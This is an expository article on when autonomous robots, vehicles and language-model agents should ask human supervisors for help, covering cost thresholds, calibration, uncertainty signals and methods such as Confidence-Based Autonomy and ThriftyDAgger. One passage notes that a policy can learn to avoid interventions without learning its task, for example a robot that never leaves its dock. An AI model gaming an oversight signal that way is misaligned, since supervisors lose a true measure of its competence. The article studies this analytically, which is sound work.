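# When autonomous systems should ask people for help, and whether the help lasts

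## What happens when an autonomous system asks for help

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, as delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents that run on language models do much of the time. Sooner or later each of them meets a situation it cannot handle, and a person, called the supervisor, has to answer a question, permit an action or take the controls. A request is the system's call for the supervisor's help. An intervention is anything a supervisor does that changes the system's behavior, whether or not the system asked for help.

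Engineers usually want an intervention to get the system past its current difficulty and to reduce the help it needs next time, but it is easy to get one result without the other.

### A blocked corridor

Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, describe a case from their years of running four service robots, the CoBots, in university buildings. The CoBots carried objects and escorted visitors without a human chaperone. One day a building occupant blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes. The CoBots' navigation software assumed that only people would stand in the way, so it did not look for another route. A CoBot that met the boxes stopped and emailed its developers. Such emails give the robot's latest location estimate, the state of its task and the reason it is stuck. The developers later lowered the robots' top speed near the occupant's office to reduce the noise, which the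 occupant had presumably objected to.

The email was the request, and whatever the developers did to free the robot was the intervention. The robot's rule to stop and wait was part of its policy, which is what a system uses to choose its next action. People wrote the CoBots' navigation rules by hand, but in most newer systems the policy is a trained model. The speed limit was a lasting but indirect change, because it removed somebody's reason for putting boxes in the corridor without making the robot any better at dealing with them.

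### Completing the task, restoring safety, correcting the model

An intervention can complete the task, restore safety or correct the model, and it can do any one of these without the others. If boxes block a delivery robot and a passer-by moves them, the robot can complete its delivery. Nobody is safer, because the robot had already stopped, and its model is unchanged. If the robot had instead stopped across a fire exit, a developer could restore safety by steering it remotely into an alcove, but the parcel would still be undelivered and the model unchanged. A developer could also read the log the next morning, mark what the robot should have done and retrain the model, which would correct it too late to help with that delivery.

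Some help can never become a correction, because the system is physically unable to do the task itself. The CoBots, for example, have no arms and cannot press elevator buttons. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) describe how a CoBot drives to the elevator and waits for someone to come by. If nobody comes, it goes to an office and asks the person there to walk back with it, then tries another office if the answer is no. At the elevator, it asks the helper to press the call button and hold the doors, and once inside it asks for the right floor. A better policy might find a willing helper sooner, but the robot would still need one on every trip.

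The CoBots' records also show that operators' resets got lost robots moving again, while a new localization algorithm made them get lost less often. Over 3,199 deployments and 1,006 km, operators had to step in on 196 deployments to reset a robot that had lost track of its position. The new algorithm raised the mean distance between interventions from 4.79 km to 8.13 km. The old and new algorithms ran in different periods, so this is not a controlled comparison, though the gain appeared on every floor with enough data to compare. Biswas and Veloso also report that more than 80 percent of the interventions came within the first half kilometre, largely because the operator had given the robot a wrong starting position.

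Human help can also lead to a crash. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two crashes into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. In one, three sensors on a Serve Robotics robot failed at once and it went through the glass. The company then changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. In the other, dull light hid the glass from a Coco Robotics robot's sensors, and a remote operator chose to steer around a post by going through the shelter. Coco responded by giving its operators more training. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026) reported that a month before the crash, the company had announced a model that would no longer rely on remote drivers.

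Correcting the model works when the data come from moments where it fails. *AutoIntervene* (2026) trained robot policies on short stretches in which an operator took over at a point of failure. After two rounds, the mean success rate across seven manipulation tasks had risen by 49.1 percentage points. Recording additional full demonstrations helped less, because much of the recording time went to things the policy could already do.

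### Who decides when the supervisor steps in

In a human-gated design, the supervisor watches the system and decides when to step in. In a system-gated design, which robotics papers call robot-gated, the system decides, and the supervisor can do other work until a request arrives. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) defines each gate as a function that outputs 1 for "step in" and 0 for "carry on". The human gate is I(s, a, h), where s is the situation, a is the action the system is about to take and h is the action the person would take instead. The system's gate is I(s, a), without h, so the system has to judge whether its action is wrong without knowing what the person would do.

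Human gating avoids that difficulty, but the supervisor must watch the whole run and react at once when danger appears. System gating removes the need for constant attention but introduces two kinds of error. Over-asking is requesting help that isn't needed, and under-asking is failing to request help that is. Cai and colleagues show both in a driving simulator, using a gate that sent a request whenever the policy's candidate actions differed by more than a fixed amount. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human expert saw a need to step in, but the gate sent no request. Later, the gate sent a request on a curve that the policy had already learned to handle.

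Many working systems have both gates, so the system can ask for help and the person can interrupt. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has neither gate. It mixes the person's corrections with the policy's actions, and control never passes completely from one to the other.

### Advice, approval and takeover

A separate choice is how much the supervisor may do. With advice, the supervisor supplies information and the system keeps acting. With approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. In a takeover, the supervisor performs the actions.

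California has written part of this distinction into law. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a "remote assistant" as someone away from the driver's seat who gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may set revised goals or alert the vehicle that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The assistant may not drive, which is the role of a "remote driver," who controls braking, steering and acceleration in real time. The department announced the adoption of these rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

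Software agents ask for help in similar ways, including requests for approval and takeover. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for a web-browsing agent, lists confirmation prompts that seek the user's approval before critical actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, that agent pauses when a task needs a login and asks the user to take control of its browser.

Engineers have long graded such arrangements. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for software agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant gives feedback and may be unable to take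 control. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action still has low autonomy.

The choice also affects what the system can learn later. A takeover leaves a step-by-step record of the right actions, while a request for approval yields only a single yes or no, and a no does not show what the system should have done.

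### Why trained policies run into trouble

A policy that learns by copying a person trains on the situations that the person's actions lead to, but then has to work in the situations that its own actions lead to, as Brown explains in *Interactive Imitation Learning*. If a car using such a policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, where the person never drifted, the training data hold no example of how to get back, and another error becomes more likely. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because developers usually train and test them on examples from the same source. The problem is a case of distribution shift, in which a system in use meets situations unlike those it trained on. New surroundings can also cause distribution shift, as when rain washes a bus shelter's glass clean.

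To ask for help at the right moments, a system needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence are then correct. Distribution shift can make calibration worse, because a model may remain confident on inputs unlike its training data.

A correction has been retained if the system later handles the same and similar situations correctly with no person present. A fall in the number of interventions is weaker evidence of retention. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that interventions alone do not fully specify a task, so a policy can learn to avoid them without learning the task. For example, a delivery robot could avoid interventions by never leaving its dock.

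### Confidence-Based Autonomy

Robots asked people questions before anyone systematically used the answers to train them. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed that a remotely driven robot should make requests of its human operator and treat the operator as another limited, imprecise source of information. They later tried this with eight volunteers and reported the results in *Robot, asker of questions* (2003). The more expert volunteers had to drive the robot through a narrow doorway, and the robot might send a camera image with the question "Can I drive through?" One man grew tired of getting several questions in quick succession and ignored the robot until it refused to move. The answers solved the immediate problem or reset a safety limit.

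*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a learner that uses each answer from a teacher as training data. It starts with no knowledge of the task. Before each action, it computes the distance from the present situation to the most similar one a teacher has demonstrated, and its confidence in the action it would choose. It acts alone only if the distance is below one threshold and the confidence is above another. Otherwise it pauses and requests a demonstration. When the teacher supplies an action, the learner adds the situation and action to its data, retrains, updates both thresholds and carries out the teacher's action.

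A large d means the situation is unfamiliar, and a low c means it is ambiguous because similar situations have called for different actions. Confidence alone can miss unfamiliar situations. If the demonstrations form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where they have no data.

Chernova and Veloso set the distance threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. To set the confidence threshold for each boundary between actions, they tested the classifier on data held back from training and averaged the confidence of its mistakes. Some of those mistakes will normally lie above the average, so the learner makes some confident errors without asking for help. In the other half of the method, Corrective Demonstration, the teacher therefore watches the learner and, after a mistake, names the action it should have taken.

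One study used a simulated highway to compare five ways of choosing demonstrations. The learner's car moved at 60 mph among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or shift left or right.

| Source of the demonstrations | Demonstrations used | Share of final test spent touching another car |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner's requests, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
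| Learner's requests, several adjusting thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher's corrections of mistakes only | 547 | 0% |
| Requests (adjusting thresholds) and corrections together | 703 | 0% |

With adjusting thresholds, the learner stopped asking for help after 504 demonstrations but still hit other cars. When a system stops asking, that shows only that it has become confident. Corrections removed the remaining collisions. Using corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but it needed the teacher's full attention throughout and led to more crashes during training, 278 against 188. In the combined method, requests supplied 83 percent of all demonstrations, but corrections supplied 73 percent of the last hundred.

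The final test used a stretch of road absent from training, without a teacher, so it gives some evidence that the system retained what it learned, though only in one simulator. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, and the simulator paused during every request, whereas traffic on a real highway would keep moving. The method also assumes that the teacher is an expert. *Q-OIL* (2026), an analysis of real interventions in robot manipulation, found that people's corrections were suboptimal and sometimes conflicted with what the policy was learning.

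### The spread to cars and software agents

Robot learning took up the idea quickly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats it as a family of methods in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, as in DAgger, the robot requests help, or a person takes control. Driverless vehicles such as Waymo's receive remote assistance, in which a person gives advice from a distance while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. This help is less closely tied to learning. California defines a remote assistant in terms of helping the vehicle continue its trip or stop safely, so an arrangement can meet the definition even if the assistant's answers are never used to train the driving policy.

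Language-model agents now ask for help as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of the same study, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. New users approve all actions automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent, according to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These figures do not show how many of the questions were worth asking, or how many necessary ones the agent never asked.

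### The order of the decisions

A designer's decisions roughly follow the course of a request. The designer first weighs the time a question takes from someone against the harm a mistake could do, then chooses what signal will show that the system needs help. For a language-model agent, the designer also considers how the question is worded, because the answer to a vague question is of little use. Some requests have to come before the system acts, because an action such as deleting files or driving off a kerb may leave it in an irreversible state, one from which it cannot recover by its own actions.

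When a system asks for help, someone must be free to answer, with enough context and time to answer well. This gets harder when a few supervisors serve a large fleet. The designer must also decide what the system does while it waits. Chernova and Veloso assumed that their learner could pause, but a car in traffic needs a minimal risk condition it can reach without help. Other systems may need a guard, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions without changing the policy. The waiting behavior must work before the system makes its first request, because an answer may never come.

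Last, the designer decides which interventions should become training data and how to test whether the system retains what it learned. The test has to place the system in the same situation again, and in similar ones, without the supervisor.

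## Deciding whether a request is worth its cost

A request is worth making when, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs. Let p be the system's chance of success if it acts alone, q its chance with a supervisor's help, L the loss if the task fails and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, plus c. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when

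(q − p)L > c

or, put as a threshold, when p is below q − c/L.

Suppose a delivery robot is deciding whether it can squeeze past a trolley in a corridor. If it gets wedged, someone will spend 40 minutes freeing it, so L = 40. A supervisor needs 2 minutes to look through the robot's camera and answer, so c = 2. The supervisor sometimes misjudges the gap, so q = 0.95. The robot should ask when p is below q − c/L = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. At p = 0.80, help prevents an average of 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes of loss for 2 minutes of the supervisor's time. At p = 0.93, it prevents only 0.8 minutes, so the robot should act without asking.

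The threshold rises with the time a failure would waste. It would be 0.45 if a failure wasted only 4 minutes and 0.945 if it wasted 400. It always stays below q, because there is no point in spending time on help from someone who would do no better. The supervisor's error rate therefore belongs in the calculation, and c should include any time the system spends waiting for a supervisor to become free.

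Many agents instead ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, which can be right for only one ratio of c to L. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared the two approaches on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. Their agent estimated how much the answers to each possible question would improve its final choice, then subtracted the cost of asking. With a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold. Across four kinds of task and several costs, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. By the same calculation, a question is worthless if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is.

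### When the answer also teaches the system

The basic rule counts only the present task. If the system retains the answer with probability r, and retaining it would save V later, the system should ask when

(q − p)L + rV > c.

If an answer about trolleys has a one-in-ten chance of lasting and would save 10 minutes of future help, then rV = 1 and the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95 − (2 − 1)/40 = 0.925. The robot should now ask at p = 0.91, where it would otherwise have gone ahead without asking. If rV is larger than c, asking is worthwhile even when the supervisor is no more likely to succeed than the robot.

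This benefit is easy to claim even when it doesn't exist. If nobody uses the supervisors' answers for training, r is zero, and every request made at a p between 0.90 and 0.925 takes more time than it saves. V can also be close to zero if the situation will never come up again.

Teaching a system usually takes longer than taking over its task, so the two kinds of help need separate time estimates. Suppose a person needs 2 minutes to take over or 6 to teach, and a successful lesson would save 20 minutes later. Teaching is worth the extra 4 minutes only if r, the probability that the lesson succeeds, is above 0.2. *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) applies this reasoning to a known sequence of factory tasks, where people teach the robot only those skills that cover enough later tasks to justify the teaching time, and do the remaining tasks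 themselves.

A system can learn the probability r as it works. Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, built a planner for a robot that packs objects from a conveyor. The robot can ask a person to teach it a skill, do the task or state a preference. The planner estimates the chance that teaching will succeed and lowers the estimate after each failed lesson. When a skill proves too hard to learn, the planner assigns those tasks to the person, whereas planners without this estimate kept requesting lessons that failed. Its total cost was lower than the best alternative's by 12 to 20 percent in simulation and 23 percent on the physical conveyor.

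A system can also learn from trying alone, which is a reason to ask less. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023), a robot weighs the human effort of giving a demonstration against the effort of recovering the robot after a failure. Where it has little experience, it uses an optimistic value of p, so it sometimes tries the task and learns how good it is. This reduced total human effort on two simulated tasks and one real one. The optimism makes sense only because a failure in these tasks takes a known amount of someone's time to fix. It would be a bad policy where a failure could do serious harm, such as near a staircase the robot could fall down.

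### What happens when p is wrong

The rule is only as good as the system's estimate of p, whatever signal that estimate comes from. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates are all 0.10 too high. It still compares them with 0.90, so it fails to ask when the true p is between 0.80 and 0.90, even though it should. At a true p of 0.85, it accepts an expected loss of 6 minutes when asking would have reduced the total to 4. If its estimates are all 0.10 too low, it asks unnecessarily when the true p is between 0.90 and 1. At a true p of 0.95, asking the supervisor brings no benefit and wastes 2 minutes.

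Both mistakes waste 2 minutes on average, because the average loss from a wrong decision is L times the distance between the true p and the threshold. Over-asking is easier to notice because it takes 2 minutes every time, and supervisors will complain. Under-asking usually loses no time but occasionally loses 40 minutes, so a team can run an overconfident system for weeks without seeing a problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that for a constant bias in either direction, expected cost rises with the size of the bias.

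Most measurements of language-model agents show overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that an agent built on the same model would solve, or had solved, each of 100 hard programming tasks. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, its average estimate was 73 percent, but the actual success rate was 35 percent. Smaller models can be more overconfident than larger ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models gave their estimates before any work began. On one set of command-line tasks, the gap between estimated and actual success was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

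The effect of this overconfidence depends on the threshold. With the robot's threshold of 90 percent, an agent that put its chance of success at 73 percent when it was really 35 percent would still ask, so the error would do no harm. If a failure lost only 5 minutes, the threshold would be 55 percent, and the agent would go ahead when it should have asked.

Developers can correct an agent's inflated estimates of success if it still gives higher estimates to the tasks it is more likely to complete. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's estimates for 87 open mathematical conjectures. The average estimate was 0.617, but the model resolved only 9. Still, a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it failed on about 71 percent of the time. It resolved three of the eight conjectures with estimates in the 0.80s, so a developer could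 treat such an estimate as a chance of roughly 0.4. Rescaling can't fix estimates that rank tasks poorly. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews until they were almost perfectly calibrated, but the reviews still barely distinguished good work from bad. An agent that succeeds on 35 percent of its tasks and estimates 0.35 for each one is well calibrated, but if it asks for help whenever its estimate is below 0.90, it will ask about every task.

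### The thresholds that language models use

A language model that can choose between acting and asking has a threshold whether or not anyone set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it for eight models from four families, using records of real decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would label Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose to act on it or escalate to a person. (A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about driverless cars, served as a side check.)

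The researchers included an accuracy figure in the prompt to separate the threshold from the model's estimate of its own ability. In a loan case, for example, they might tell the model that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They plotted each model's escalation rate against the stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent escalation.

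Every model escalated less often as accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases varied widely. This threshold rose from 56 percent for Qwen3.5-9B to 81 percent for the larger Qwen3.5-397B, but fell from 91 percent for GPT-5-nano to 53 percent for the larger GPT-5-mini. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line crossed 50 percent escalation only beyond 100 percent accuracy, so by that estimate they would escalate more than half of the cases they were certain to get right.

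None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in this part of the study gave no costs. The researchers assume that the person is always right, which makes q equal to 1 and the ideal threshold 1 − c/L. Under that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B behaved as if a mistake cost about 2.3 times as much as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about 11 times as much. A company that replaced one model with another from the same family could change its supervisors' workload severalfold without changing the instructions.

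The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the ideal policy was to act only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent. They then counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating. They also tried extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers.

| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
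|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both the costs and room to think so that it could calculate whether to ask. Fine-tuning improved its choices further. The researchers trained it on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of asking. It then chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film ratings, which were absent from its training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score on bookings and loans fell to about 84 percent, and to between 48 and 68 percent at the four-to-one cost ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75 and 85 percent. Fine-tuning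 had taught it to apply the rule but had not made it better at estimating p.

Deployed agents seldom receive a reliable accuracy figure, and without one, stating the costs has had much less effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the top penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent confident. The models still answered nearly everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The researchers then applied the correct threshold outside the model, using the confidence each model had stated. On the hardest exam, this improved all ten scores under high penalties, but because the models were overconfident, all ten stayed below zero, which is the score for never answering.

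In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they did badly because those estimates were too high. This result is compatible with the exam result, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments tested different things. The contracts always had the same stakes, so they tested whether a model acts on its p, while the exam penalties tested whether it adjusts to a change in L.

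A rise in requests after a change of prompt can also give the false impression that an agent is weighing costs. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied small open models that were told to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. The explicit option to abstain made the models abstain more without making them apply the threshold. To find out whether an agent weighs costs, a designer has to vary the costs and keep the wording the same.

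These results are a reason to make the comparison in ordinary code outside the model, where changing L always moves the threshold. The code still needs a p that suits the task. Moon fitted an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, and at a threshold of 0.75 it did worse than just letting the models answer "I abstain".

### Waiting for more evidence

So far the system has decided once, before acting, but often it could work a little longer and then decide. For example, the robot at p = 0.85 should ask under the basic rule. Asking now takes 2 minutes and adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, for a total of 4. But the robot may be able to edge forward and scan the gap first. Suppose the scan raises p to 0.975 four times in five, in which case the robot goes ahead with an expected loss of 1 minute. The other time, it lowers p to 0.35 and the robot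 asks, with an expected loss of 4 minutes. The average loss after scanning is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 minutes, so the scan is worthwhile if it takes less than 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 minutes.

On average the scan leaves p at 0.85, but it is useful because its result can change what the robot does. If the scan could only move p to 0.82 or 0.88, the robot would ask in either case and the scan would be wasted. Edging forward must also be safe, since waiting has no value if the extra step gets the robot stuck.

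*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out the general case for a method called Bayesian self-escalation. The helper is a stronger language model rather than a person, so c is the cost of computing and delay. As a small model writes its answer, the method updates p from signs of uncertainty in the text so far. At each step it compares the cost of asking now with the cost of continuing for one more step and then making the best choice. Shaikh solves this optimal-stopping problem backwards from the last step, where no more evidence can arrive and the threshold is again q − c/L. Under simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the signs are independent of each other given the outcome, the best policy is a threshold on p that can change from step to step.

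Most of the evidence comes from a simulation built to satisfy those assumptions. Answers took 40 steps, and the small model was right 60 percent of the time and the helper 90 percent. The threshold at the last step was 0.75, but before then the best policy asked only if p had fallen to a threshold between 0.02 and 0.08, because another step added little cost and was informative. This policy asked on 40 percent of tasks and got 96.0 percent right. A short-sighted rule that compared asking now only with finishing alone asked on 68 percent, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4 percent right at a higher cost. One constant threshold, tuned by hand and checked at every step, reached 95.8 percent for the same cost as the best policy, so most of the benefit came from checking repeatedly and very little from changing the threshold over time.

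False confidence reduced accuracy more than a crude threshold did. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the failing answers look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the small model made fewer requests for help.

Shaikh's one test on real models paired a coding model of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion on 257 short programming tasks. It used a constant threshold, so it did not test the optimal-stopping policy. Alone, the small model solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the larger one 80.9 percent. When the small model handed over 37 percent of the tasks partway through, the pair solved 74.7 percent and generated about as many tokens (pieces of text) as the small model did alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over took about 40 percent more tokens for the same accuracy. The gain therefore came from giving up early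 on hopeless attempts, not from waiting.

Waiting to decide whether to ask for help is useful only if the new evidence distinguishes success from failure, and on longer tasks it often doesn't. Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each programming task. Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by nearly the same amount on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. By the last check, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17 percent, below its true success rate of 27 percent, so an agent that waited until then would have asked for help too often instead of too rarely.

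Help can also lose value as the agent waits for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tool-using tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 percent of the time. Supplying the detail after a tenth of the work raised that to 78 percent. Supplying it after three tenths raised it to only 50 percent, and after seven tenths it made no difference. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were worth supplying until about halfway through. In the terms of the rule, q falls while the agent waits, because by then it has built on a wrong guess. Shaikh's model omits this loss because it holds q constant.

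Shaikh also assumes that the small model stops work once it asks, but an agent that needs one fact from a person can carry on with other parts of the job. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search old records, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on the fact. It can also keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If the agent has no other work to do, it should search first when interrupting the person would be very disruptive. In one worked example, it should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but only after three failed searches if an interruption is as bad as eight periods.

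Having other work to do can make it right to ask sooner. A purchasing agent that still has to add up delivery costs should ask the manager straight away and do the sums while it waits, because searching for the answer itself would delay them. In one example, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50 to 75 percent when the agent had one unit of other work, and asking at once was still the best plan. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of over-asking.

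## Detecting that help is needed

The cost rule depends on p, the system's chance of success if it acts alone. A robot cannot look p up, so it computes signals that tend to rise when p falls, such as how much several versions of its policy disagree, and asks for help when a signal is high. Every signal in use fails to detect some kinds of trouble.

### Disagreement, novelty, risk and variance

To measure disagreement, a developer trains several policies on different random samples of the same demonstrations. The policies usually agree where demonstrations are plentiful and diverge where they are sparse. If each policy outputs an action with D components, such as movement along three axes and the opening of a gripper, the disagreement in situation s is

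U(s) = [Var(a₁) + … + Var(a_D)] / D

where Var(a₁) is the variance of the first component across the policies. EnsembleDAgger, a method from 2019, used this variance to decide when a robot should request help.

Disagreement between policies doesn't reveal mistakes that they all make, and they often make the same mistakes because they learned from the same demonstrations. The gate that missed the turning car in Cai and colleagues' simulator relied on disagreement. Disagreement also causes false alarms when several actions are equally good. For example, if a robot can pass a box on either side, half the policies may go left and half right.

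A robot can measure novelty more directly by comparing its situation with the training data. Chernova and Veloso's learner used the distance to the nearest demonstration, which works poorly on camera images because they contain so many numbers. Newer methods compare the features that a neural network computes from the image. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the squared Mahalanobis distance

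m² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the current list of features, μ is its average over the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more if the training data hardly varied in that direction. With a single feature that averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 would give m² = (6/2)² = 9.

A repainted corridor may be unfamiliar but harmless, while a familiar situation may still be difficult. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot bringing a spoon close to a person's mouth, which leaves little room for error even if the robot has seen it many times.

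The method estimates the risk that the robot will fail the task as 1 − Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its own policy, discounted slightly for delay. A network learns Q from recorded steps. If a step reaches the goal, the target for Q is 1. Otherwise the target is γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor, which was 0.9999. Training therefore raises Q along routes that lead to the goal, starting with the steps nearest to it, and leaves Q low at dead ends.

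Risk is the closest of the four signals to 1 − p. But the network's estimate is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on, so it can be badly wrong in a new one. The software also has to detect success, which is easy when the task is putting a ring on a peg but harder when it is tidying a room.

A fourth signal is the variance of the return, where the return R is the total reward the robot will collect. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, compute it as

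Var(R) = M − Q²

where Q is now the average return and M is the average of its square. The robot learns both during ordinary training. After a step with reward r, it moves its estimate of M towards r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′, where Q′ and M′ are the estimates for the next situation. (The paper's printed update omits the r in the middle term, but squaring r + γR′ produces it.) In use, the robot requests help when the variance exceeds a threshold.

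This signal doesn't distinguish likely success from likely failure. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.09 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. A robot that asked for help only when the variance was above 0.1 would therefore go ahead when it was nearly certain to fail. Singi and colleagues reason that help makes less difference when the outcome is certain, but this holds only when that outcome is success.

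They tested the method on small grid worlds, in one of which the agent had to get past traps on a slippery floor. Each move went in the chosen direction 45 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, while the expert's moves never slipped. For comparison, they trained agents that could call the expert during training at a penalty, and each agent made about 70,000 such calls. The variance method made no calls during training, yet in the trap world it did about as well for the same number of calls after training. It did worse in a world with a shortcut that was worth taking only with the expert's help. Having trained alone, the agent had learned to go the long way round, so it never reached the place where asking for help would have been useful.

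### ThriftyDAgger

Hoque and colleagues combine disagreement, which they call novelty, with risk. Their main experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A person first gave 30 demonstrations, and the researchers trained five policies on random samples of them. The robot then tried the task alone, and the risk network learned from these attempts and the demonstrations.

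The supervisor sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot should request help, which was 1 percent in this experiment. The algorithm computes the novelty of every situation the robot has visited and sets the novelty threshold at the (1 − α) quantile, so that 1 percent of those situations lie above it. It sets the risk threshold in the same way. During a run, the robot hands over control as soon as either score exceeds its threshold.

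The novelty and risk tests each get their own 1 percent, so together they can use almost twice the budget. Novelty triggered a handover on 1.15 percent of steps and risk on 0.79 percent. The budget also fixes how often the robot asks for help, so even a policy that never fails would ask in its riskiest 1 percent of situations.

The conditions for taking control back are stricter than those for handing it over, which keeps control from passing back and forth around a single threshold. At each step of the intervention, the robot compares the action it would have taken with the supervisor's. It resumes only when the squared difference is below the average for situations the supervisor has handled and the risk is below the median for situations the robot has visited. After each attempt at the task, the algorithm retrains the policies on the supervisor's actions and recalculates its thresholds.

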